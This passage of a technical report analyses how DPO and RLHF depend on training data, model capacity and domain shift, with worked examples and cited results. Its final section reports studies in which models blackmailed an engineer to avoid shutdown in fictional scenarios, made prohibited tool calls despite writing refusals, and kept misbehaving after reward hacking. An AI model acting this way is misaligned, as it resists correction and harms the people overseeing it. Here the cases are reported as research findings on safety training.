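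## How limited model capacity makes the training mix matter

The closed form for the optimal policy gives every response to every prompt its own adjustment. A lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt and response could do this, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Most of the theory assumes that this difference doesn't matter. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that the model can represent the optimal policy for any bounded reward. They call the assumption standard and note that deriving the DPO loss already requires it.

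Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, drop the assumption that the policy is unrestricted but keep everything else favourable: preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, data are unlimited, and the optimiser finds the true minimum of the loss. Under these conditions, the behaviour policy $\mu$ would cancel out for an unrestricted policy, but it still affects the solution for a restricted one.

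### DPO as a weighted projection

Every policy has an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The policies that a model can represent therefore correspond to a set of rewards that it can express. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$, let $r^*$ be the true reward, and let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times that raters compared $y$ with $y'$ at prompt $x$. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward is

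$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \text{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'|x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'|x)\big),$$

where $p_r$ is the Bradley–Terry preference probability under reward $r$. Geometrically, $r^*$ is a point, $\mathcal{R}$ is a surface, and DPO picks the point on the surface nearest to $r^*$. The comparison counts determine what "nearest" means. If $r^*$ lies on the surface, the distance is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the model class is misspecified, meaning that it contains no member matching the process that generated the data, and different counts generally lead to different policies.

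Pukdee and colleagues' result has the same form, but it concerns preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, where no assignment of rewards fits the raters' choices. When model capacity is the limit, a fitting assignment exists but the model can't express it.

### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, no prompt, and rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter:

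$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third and has an expected reward of 2. The implicit rewards are $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$, up to a constant. Response 3's implicit reward is therefore always halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest.

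Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Raters prefer response 1 by a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta = 1$ and matches these comparisons perfectly. But this value of $\theta$ also pushes response 2, the best one, below response 3. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between responses 1 and 2, response 2 is better by a true reward gap of 1, so DPO sets $-2\beta\theta = 1$ and $\theta$ has the right sign.

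Gopalan and colleagues prove the direction of these changes for large $\beta$. The figures below are this report's own arithmetic for $\beta = 10$.

| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 36.7%, 30.1%, 33.2% | 1.97 |
| Nearly all 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 31.7%, 35.0%, 33.3% | 2.02 |
| Nearly all 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 26.9%, 40.2%, 32.9% | 2.07 |
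| All three equally | −0.043 | 31.9%, 34.8%, 33.3% | 2.01 |
| RLHF optimum | −0.053 | 31.6%, 35.1%, 33.3% | 2.02 |

In the first row, training makes the best response the least likely and lowers the expected reward, even though the raters were consistent and the optimiser worked correctly. The policy in the third row gets the most reward, but only by moving too far from the reference policy. After the KL penalty, it scores 1.94 on the RLHF objective, which is worse than the 2.00 from not training.

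A plausible dataset can produce the bad outcome. $\theta$ turns positive once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up about 65% of the total, if the other two kinds of pair are equally common. A behaviour policy gives such a mix if it produces response 2 less than about 12% of the time and responses 1 and 3 equally often. A weak model that rarely writes the best answer might easily do this.

The changes in the table are small because $\beta = 10$ keeps the policy close to the reference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for $\beta$ in practice. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would choose response 1 more than 99% of the time after training on the first dataset, and response 2 more than 99% of the time after training on the second.

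A second parameter would solve the problem, because the policy could then express any three rewards. More capacity doesn't help in the same way when the preferences violate Bradley–Terry. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two problems by adding the log-odds that response 1 is preferred to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The sum is zero under Bradley–Terry, as it is here ($-1+2-1$), but about 4.3 in Choi and colleagues' three-response example.

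Wills and colleagues bound how far DPO's loss must stay above the lowest loss any predictor could reach. One term in the bound comes from limited capacity and shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The other is proportional to the average square of the triangle sum and does not shrink. The bound applies to the loss, not to how far the policy moves when $\mu$ changes. Still, it suggests that using a larger model should reduce the capacity problem but not the Bradley–Terry problem.

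### Why two-stage RLHF behaves differently

In Gopalan and colleagues' analysis, RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model is a separate network, which they assume learns $r^*$ accurately. With enough capacity and unlimited data, the reward model learns the rewards 2, 3 and 1 (up to a constant) from any dataset in the table, as long as that dataset's comparisons link all three responses. RLHF trains the restricted policy only in the second stage, on the policy's own samples instead of the rated pairs.

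For large $\beta$ the policy stays near the reference parameters $\theta_0$, and the optimum is approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,r^*(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)\,\big].$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes as each combination of parameters changes. $F^{\dagger}$ is its generalised inverse. In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the expectation is $(2-3)/3 = -1/3$. $F$ is $2/3$, which gives $\theta^* \approx -0.05$.

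The formula also shows which reward model errors are harmless. Response 3 has a gradient of zero, so its reward drops out, and to a first approximation the reward model only needs to get the gap between responses 1 and 2 right. More generally, an error is harmless if its product with these gradients averages to zero over the reference policy's responses.

RLHF also projects $r^*$ onto the expressible rewards, finding the one with the smallest squared distance from $r^*$, averaged over prompts from $\rho$ and responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If raters compare independent draws from the reference policy and the differences in reward are small, expanding the DPO loss to second order gives almost the same projection. This is why the row with equal comparisons comes close to the RLHF optimum, and it counts in favour of the textbook recipe.

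All of this depends on the reward model being good. If it could express only rewards of the form $(a, -a, 0)$, it would make the same mistake as DPO. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward class is too small, the reverse is true. If both are too small in exactly the same way, the two methods do equally well.

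It isn't obvious which case is typical. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policies they train, and Shi and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But they argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to adjust each token according to how the response is likely to continue, which depends on the base model as well as the reward.

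The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and an existing harmlessness model served as the true reward. RLHF outperformed an online version of DPO when that reward was available and half the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was deliberately weak. These results fit the theory, although the models are very small by current standards.

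### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, tries to reach the RLHF solution without training a reward model. It gives every response in the training data an extra number, $\delta(x,y)$, and adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. If these numbers were completely free, they could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

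$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)\big] = 0.$$

This is the expectation from the RLHF formula with $\delta$ in place of the reward, so the extra numbers can absorb only the parts of the reward that don't affect RLHF's policy.

In the example, the condition is $\delta_1 = \delta_2$, so the reward of response 3 can be set independently. Setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$, $\delta_1=\delta_2=0$ and $\delta_3 = -1.5$ gives rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These have the same gaps as 2, 3 and 1, so every comparison fits exactly, regardless of how often it appears in the mix. $\theta$ is therefore −0.05 for any mix that links all three responses.

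The guarantee holds for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO would still set $\beta\theta=-0.5$, giving an expected reward of 2.20, but the exact RLHF optimum would be close to $\theta=-1$, with an expected reward of 2.42.

The method that Gopalan and colleagues ran also differs from their theory. For a dataset of $n$ pairs, $\delta$ has $2n$ entries, and their implementation estimates the expectation from the responses in the dataset. If the model has more than $2n$ parameters and the gradients are linearly independent, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the estimated condition, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the exact condition with a penalty on each batch, which lets $\delta$ differ slightly from zero. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the theory explains the gains from full fine-tuning.

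The gains are large. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on two other datasets, then repeated the tests with training and test examples from the same dataset. In all twelve combinations of model, dataset and setting, models trained with AuxDPO scored the better response above the worse one more often than models trained with DPO. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B writing its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

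| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's advantage was also especially clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as a theory about limited capacity would predict. However, these experiments compare algorithms on the same data without varying how often each pair appears, so they don't measure how much DPO's dependence on the training mix matters in a real language model.

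### Changing the chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues come closer to measuring it, although their theory leaves out capacity limits. Their theorem gives the same formula as for OLMo 3's large-versus-small pairs, $\pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, when the winning responses are drawn from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the losing ones independently from $\pi_l$. They stress that the theorem doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry, although pairs drawn this way always satisfy it.

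The independence assumption fails for ordinary comparisons, where a rater picks one of two responses. Suppose $\mu$ produces A and B equally often, raters prefer A 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. DPO makes A nine times as likely as B. A makes up 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers, so the formula would make A only 5.4 times as likely. If the developer discards pairs of identical responses, the formula gives 81 times. The formula is best treated as a description of datasets that take winners and losers from separate sources.

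Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. To test this, they took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and collected five responses to each prompt. A separate reward model ranked the five from best to worst. The table gives the results for about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

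| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the chosen responses moved the score by about 11 points, compared with about 3 for replacing the rejected ones. The differences on the other benchmarks were mostly smaller and less regular. In a further test, widening the quality gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

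The prompts and the starting model were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the trained policy depends on which responses are in the data. It doesn't identify the cause. Limited capacity, preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, missing responses and finite data could all contribute.

In another theorem, Pan and colleagues claim that a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the comparisons. That can't be right for models with shared parameters. In the one-parameter example, training only on comparisons between responses 1 and 3 lowers the probability of response 2 from 33% to 30%.

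### From responses to prompts

A model that shares parameters across prompts may have to give up some accuracy on one prompt to gain some on another. How often each prompt appears in training then determines which trade is worthwhile. A policy that can choose its response to each prompt independently can ignore these frequencies.

Suppose users ask either for an explanation or for a single fact. Raters prefer a long answer to a short one 90% of the time for explanations and 20% of the time for facts. The model is so limited that it must write a long answer with the same probability for every request. Let the reference probability be 50% and $\beta = 1$. An unrestricted policy would write long answers to 90% of explanation requests and 20% of fact requests, whatever the mix of requests.

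| Share of explanation requests | Long answers, DPO | Long answers, RLHF with an exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 26% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 90% | 83% | 86% |

DPO's answer here is the average preference rate over the training prompts, while RLHF averages the reward gaps. Both depend heavily on the prompt distribution $\rho$, so a perfect reward model removes the dependence on $\mu$ but not on $\rho$. RLHF has the practical advantage that a developer can change the mix of prompts in its second stage without collecting new human comparisons, provided that the reward model is accurate on those prompts. A real language model can tell these requests apart, so its compromises will be much subtler.

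Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs come from a new distribution but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. In preference learning, the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the preferred response, so prompt shifts and response shifts are both covariate shifts. A preference shift changes the relation itself, so it is not a covariate shift.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that if the model class contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice with enough data, even when the test inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs. If the class is misspecified, the best choice is to weight each training example by how common its input is at test time, divided by how common it is in training. *When is Importance Weighting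 Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that an unweighted fit finds the model closest to the truth on the training inputs, which may be far from the best one on the test inputs.

Suppose 90% of the training requests in the example are for explanations, but only 10% of requests in use will be. The weights are then $1/9$ for explanations and 9 for facts. The weighted DPO fit writes long answers 27% of the time instead of 83%, the same as if the developer had trained on the mix of requests in use.

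Weighting requires the developer to know the future distribution, and large weights make the fit depend on a few examples. Shimodaira found that with moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between the full correction and none. With DPO, weighting also favours the policy that best predicts preferences on the new pairs, which may not be the best policy under the RLHF objective.

The training data matters even when the model class contains the true model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method can improve on the error rate of ordinary maximum likelihood. But that error is larger when the training inputs provide little information about the aspects of the model that matter for predictions on the new inputs.

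No weight can help with a kind of prompt that never appears in training, because there are no examples to apply it to. If the one-probability model trains only on requests for explanations, it reaches the lowest possible loss and then writes long answers to 90% of the requests for a fact, where raters want them 20% of the time. If the model had a separate probability for each kind of request, the one for facts wouldn't appear in the loss and would stay at 50%. A large language model falls somewhere between these extremes. Its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts depends on what pretraining has taught it to treat as similar, so it can't be predicted from the objective alone.

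## How preference-tuned models perform outside their training domain

Researchers therefore have to measure how a language model treats prompts unlike those in its preference data. Karouzos and colleagues did this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They started from base models, which have had pretraining and nothing else, and compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods. One of the five was DPO. The others were:

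- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the supervised loss and doesn't need a reference policy.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.
- Group-relative policy optimisation, a cheaper relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

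DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. PPO and group-relative policy optimisation are online methods, which sample new responses during training and score them with a reward model.

The study covers three changes of domain.

| Training domain | New domain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | How often GPT-5-nano prefers the model's summary to the human one |
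| Questions for engineers | Questions about cooking | How often GPT-5-nano prefers the model's answer to the one that people chose |
| Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | How often OpenAI's moderation system leaves the response unflagged |

The generalisation gap is the score in the training domain minus the score in the new domain. All three changes are mainly prompt shifts, though preferences may shift as well.

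### From Reddit posts to news articles

These are Llama's results after training on Reddit data alone.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Group-relative policy optimisation | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

DPO's gap between Reddit and news scores is about eight times that of group-relative policy optimisation, because DPO did much better on Reddit. Their news scores differ by less than a point, and both are at least 22 points above supervised fine-tuning alone. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are brittle when the domain changes, but these results give a developer who cares only about news summaries no reason to prefer either method.

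A developer can use the gap to see that the score on familiar prompts overstates the score on unfamiliar ones, but not to rank methods by how well they handle unfamiliar prompts. PPO's gap looks best in the table partly because PPO scores 15 points below supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, which is strange for a method that was maximising a reward fitted to Reddit comparisons.

The scores in the two domains also depend on different reference summaries. A Reddit summary has to beat the informal one that came with the post, while a news summary has to beat the published highlights. Llama already had a 29-point gap between the domains before any fine-tuning, so most of the gap after DPO may have little to do with the training.

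DPO scored 30 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning on Reddit and 22 points higher on news, which suggests that about 73% of its advantage carried over. However, a percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Measured in log-odds, which account for this, only about half of the advantage carried over.

The offline results also depend heavily on whether supervised fine-tuning comes first. Karouzos and colleagues trained on the Reddit comparisons with and without first fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. This choice changed the news score by 20 points for DPO, 12 for ORPO and 10 for KTO. The weaker DPO run scored 85.2% on Reddit but only 38.3% on news, so only the better DPO run matches group-relative policy optimisation on news.

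A small gap between Reddit and news scores can be a bad sign, as OLMo's results show. Before any fine-tuning, it scored 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. The table gives its scores after different supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on the same Reddit comparisons.

| Supervised fine-tuning before DPO | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or Reddit summaries | 41% | 40–42% | −1 to 1 |
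| Reddit and news summaries | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 |
| News summaries | 91.0% | 60.4% | 30.6 |

In the first row, the gap is close to zero because DPO hardly changed either score. The runs with large gaps are much better in both domains.

It isn't clear why DPO failed in the first row. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on both kinds of summary scored 41.5% on Reddit and the one trained only on Reddit summaries scored 43.1%. DPO with the same comparisons and loss then raised the first model's score to 88%, while the second ended at 41%. The exact DPO optimum depends on the reference policy, but a difference this large between two similar starting points looks more like an optimisation failure.

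Training on news summaries without preference labels also helped Llama. Supervised fine-tuning on both Reddit and news summaries scored 57.3% on news, almost as high as DPO or group-relative policy optimisation scored with Reddit data. Adding DPO on the Reddit comparisons after this fine-tuning raised the score to 68.5%.

The order of training also mattered. Llama scored 56.4% on news after training on news summaries and then Reddit summaries, but 35.2% in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damages summarising skills learned on Reddit. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored 54.9% after fine-tuning on news summaries alone.

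### Cooking questions and unsafe requests

The question-answering results look much better. After DPO on engineering questions, Llama's gap was between −1 and 2 points, depending on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. Karouzos and colleagues infer that qualities such as clarity and directness carry over easily between subjects.

The near-zero gap between the engineering and cooking scores looks less encouraging when compared with the scores before DPO. Llama started at 54.6% on engineering and 61.4% on cooking. Training on engineering comparisons raised its engineering score by 6 to 9 points and its cooking score by less than one. The gap is near zero because Llama was already better at cooking questions, and DPO raised its engineering score to about the same level. By this measure, the training didn't harm the cooking answers, but it didn't improve them much either. For OLMo, DPO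 changed neither score by more than a point.

The judge may also have missed some harm. Models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions in an engineering style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, Llama wrote about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. Versions trained on cooking answers during supervised fine-tuning wrote about stock, gravy and mirepoix.

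GPT-5-nano, the judge, was instructed to consider only which answer was more helpful, so a thorough answer in the wrong style could still win. This explains part of the near-zero gap, because the appropriate style was what had changed. Karouzos and colleagues therefore wrote a second, domain-aware prompt that asks for ordinary kitchen vocabulary and penalises needless engineering jargon. Human volunteers agreed with the judge 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, but this check didn't address the problem because they answered the same question about helpfulness and didn't need to know anything about cooking.

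On unsafe requests, the gaps are small because safety training did little even in its own domain, so there was not much to transfer. After group-relative policy optimisation on the cybercrime data, the moderation system left 43.9% of Llama's responses to cybercrime requests and 39.5% of its responses to violent requests unflagged, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% for the base model. One possible reason for the weak effect is that the preferred response in each training pair only has to be safer than the rejected one, and both may be unsafe.

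Some methods did better, but not reliably. Llama trained with KTO on the cybercrime data scored 70.5% on violent requests without prior supervised fine-tuning, but only 35.5% with it. One weakness of the measure is that it counts a useless response as safe if the moderation system doesn't flag it.

### Pseudo-labelling and its cost in variety

Karouzos and colleagues also used a method called pseudo-labelling to train models in the new domain without collecting human preferences there. A stronger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote a response to each prompt. They automatically labelled the teacher's response the winner and the human response in the dataset the loser. The smaller student model first learned to imitate the winners and then trained on the pairs.

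The table gives the results for news summaries. Variety measures how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning, and identical summaries would score zero.

| Method | Llama, news | OLMo, news | Llama's variety after Reddit training | Llama's variety after pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.4% | 70.5% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 78.5% | 72.3% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
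| KTO | 83.0% | 70.2% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 82.4% | 71.5% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 61.4% | 60.9% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Group-relative policy optimisation | 80.2% | 68.9% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Apart from PPO, the methods differ by only a few points, and imitating the teacher does about as well as any preference objective. This supports the study's main conclusion that how developers adapt a model to the new domain often matters more than the objective they choose.

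However, the high scores are partly a result of the test's design. The judge scores a summary by comparing it with the human reference. In a sample of 200 pairs, the same judge preferred the teacher's response to the human reference 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. Pseudo-labelling teaches the student to write like the teacher and unlike the human references, which this test rewards. People might agree with the judge, but the study compared it with human raters only on the engineering and cooking questions.

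The students also improved on Reddit posts, which they hadn't trained on. Llama scored between 95% and 97% on these posts with supervised fine-tuning and all three offline methods, while the best run trained only on Reddit data scored 89.9%. So part of the gain comes from imitating a stronger writer, regardless of the domain.

Karouzos and colleagues found that using a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data gave almost the same scores as using all of it, and they take this as evidence that relevance to the domain matters more than volume. Another possible explanation is that the student was mostly learning a style, which might not take many examples.

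These pairs, like OLMo 3's large-versus-small pairs, fit the Bradley–Terry model regardless of what people think of the responses. The implicit reward measures how much more likely the teacher was than the human writers to write a given response.

The student copies the teacher's formulaic writing as well as its strengths. After pseudo-labelling, Llama's summaries of a food column, a travel article and a football article all first stated what the article discusses, then what the author argues or describes. This template appeared in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in 0.2% of the human ones.

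When a model summarises one article 16 times, low variety may mean only that it repeatedly selects the same facts. Giving unrelated articles the same structure is harder to defend. The judge can't penalise this because it evaluates one article at a time, and each summary reads well by itself.

The pseudo-labelling results may also help explain the weak safety results. After KTO training on the teacher's replies to violent requests, OLMo gave unflagged responses to 95.8% of violent requests and 99.8% of cybercrime requests, despite having trained on no cybercrime requests. Safe behaviour can therefore carry over almost completely from violent requests to cybercrime requests. The poor results from the cybercrime comparisons are probably due more to those comparisons than to the difference between the two kinds of request. The teacher was instructed to decline firmly and offer a safe alternative,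 so its replies were much clearer examples to learn from.

### Earlier work on policies and reward models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning under prompt shift, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method uses a reward model without training the policy on it, which helps show whether a failure comes from the reward model or the policy.

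Best-of-16 beat RLHF, and RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning, on both Reddit posts and news articles. The gap between Reddit and news performance was similar for all three methods. The reward model, trained on Reddit comparisons, agreed with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news, where the raters also agree less with each other. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model lost little or no accuracy, and that best-of-16 did worse on news because the fine-tuned model generated worse candidates.

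This suggests that people's preferences about summaries don't change much between the two domains, and that the main difficulty is writing a good news summary. It also fits the later finding that adding news summaries to supervised fine-tuning helps a lot.

The results for instruction-following depended on how different the new prompts were. When the prompts came from a range of public datasets, all three methods had similar gaps. When each prompt contained several steps that built on each other, RLHF had a much smaller gap than supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, though they compared only two shifts for this task.

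RLHF also made summaries of the same post much more alike. Raising the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, which is evidence against the usual argument that the penalty preserves variety.

Later work on reinforcement learning weakens the case that supervised fine-tuning is inherently worse at handling new inputs. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the problem to training on prompts with fixed wording. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the data, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making benchmarks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that supervised fine-tuning is accurate on new mixes of problems if the training data gave enough weight to every solution method those problems need. Neither result concerns human preferences directly, but both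 imply that differences attributed to training methods may come from the data used with them.

A change in the responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than a change in the prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model trained on English comparisons of summaries. The researchers translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, then checked how often the model still gave the preferred response a higher score.

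| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2 points for translating the prompts. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy when the responses were translated, but not when only the prompts were. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With moderate changes to the responses, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so a developer who relied on its confidence would have trusted it too much.

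Translation may explain some of the drop, because it can introduce mistakes and a summary that was better in English may not be better in German. The robustness to prompts is also less reassuring than it looks, because accuracy fell surprisingly little even when the prompts were random words. This suggests that the reward model often compared the summaries with each other and made little use of the text being summarised.

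### Telling the causes apart

None of these experiments isolates a single cause of a policy's dependence on its training data, such as preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, limited capacity or missing responses.

Testing for dependence on the behaviour policy $\mu$ would require two training runs that differ only in the compared responses. Kirk and colleagues changed the test prompts but kept $\mu$ fixed. Pseudo-labelling changes the training responses, but it also changes the prompts and replaces the raters' judgements with a fixed rule. The translation experiment tests a response shift on an already trained reward model, so it can't show whether training on different responses would have produced a different reward model.

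Karouzos and colleagues trained every model through a small adapter instead of updating all its weights, so limited capacity could well have affected their results. Without runs that update all the weights, there is no way to tell how much.

Sharing weights across prompts forces compromises between them, but it can also help by letting a model apply what it has learned to prompts that never appeared in training. Reinforcement learning on Reddit posts with group-relative policy optimisation raised Llama's news score from 36.1% to 58.8% without using any news articles. If the policy could set its response to each prompt independently, this training would have left its news summaries unchanged.

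### From chat to agents

AI agents use tools for tasks such as sending emails or running code, often over many steps. Moving from chat to this work is a large prompt shift, because the model's input now includes tool definitions, documents and the results of earlier steps. The outputs also differ, since some are actions.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) found that chat-style safety training made a model behave better in chat-like tests, while its misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that refused a request when they could only write text committed violations on the same prompt when they also had tools. Sometimes a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway.

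*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, looked for the cause of such failures and for training data that would carry over better. It used fictional scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Nearly all the data Anthropic had used to train them for helpfulness and harmlessness was ordinary chat without tools. According to the paper, such data had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it wasn't enough for agents.

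One explanation is that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Extra training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

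The most informative experiments compare kinds of fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Similar agentic scenarios, ordinary good responses | 15% |
| Similar agentic scenarios, responses that reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
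| Chat with users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The chat data in the last row achieved this with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the row above. The chat prompts were also much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. So chat data can improve an agent's behaviour, although Anthropic's earlier chat data did not improve it enough.

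The difference seems to come largely from the responses. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a reply to each user and then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This comparison comes closer than any of the domain-shift experiments to changing the responses while holding the prompts fixed. But the model learned by imitating a single response to each prompt, so the result doesn't test how DPO or RLHF depends on which responses raters compared. It is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses has a large effect.

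Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model) to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks about harmful requests. Although the tools were never useful, misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios fell faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Because the users' requests stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that the surrounding context in training affects how well safety carries over.

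All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and low rates on a few scenarios don't rule out bad behaviour in others. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

Other safety methods train directly on agents' actions instead of relying on transfer from chat. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several. One trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Another turns the agent's failures into examples of how to correct them. These methods mostly cover agents that call well-defined tools. They are harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the same click can be harmless or dangerous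 depending on what is under the cursor.

Safety training that does reach agents may last. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut (2026) found that safety training survived later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agents and chat.

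## The min-max objective of self-improving robust preference optimisation

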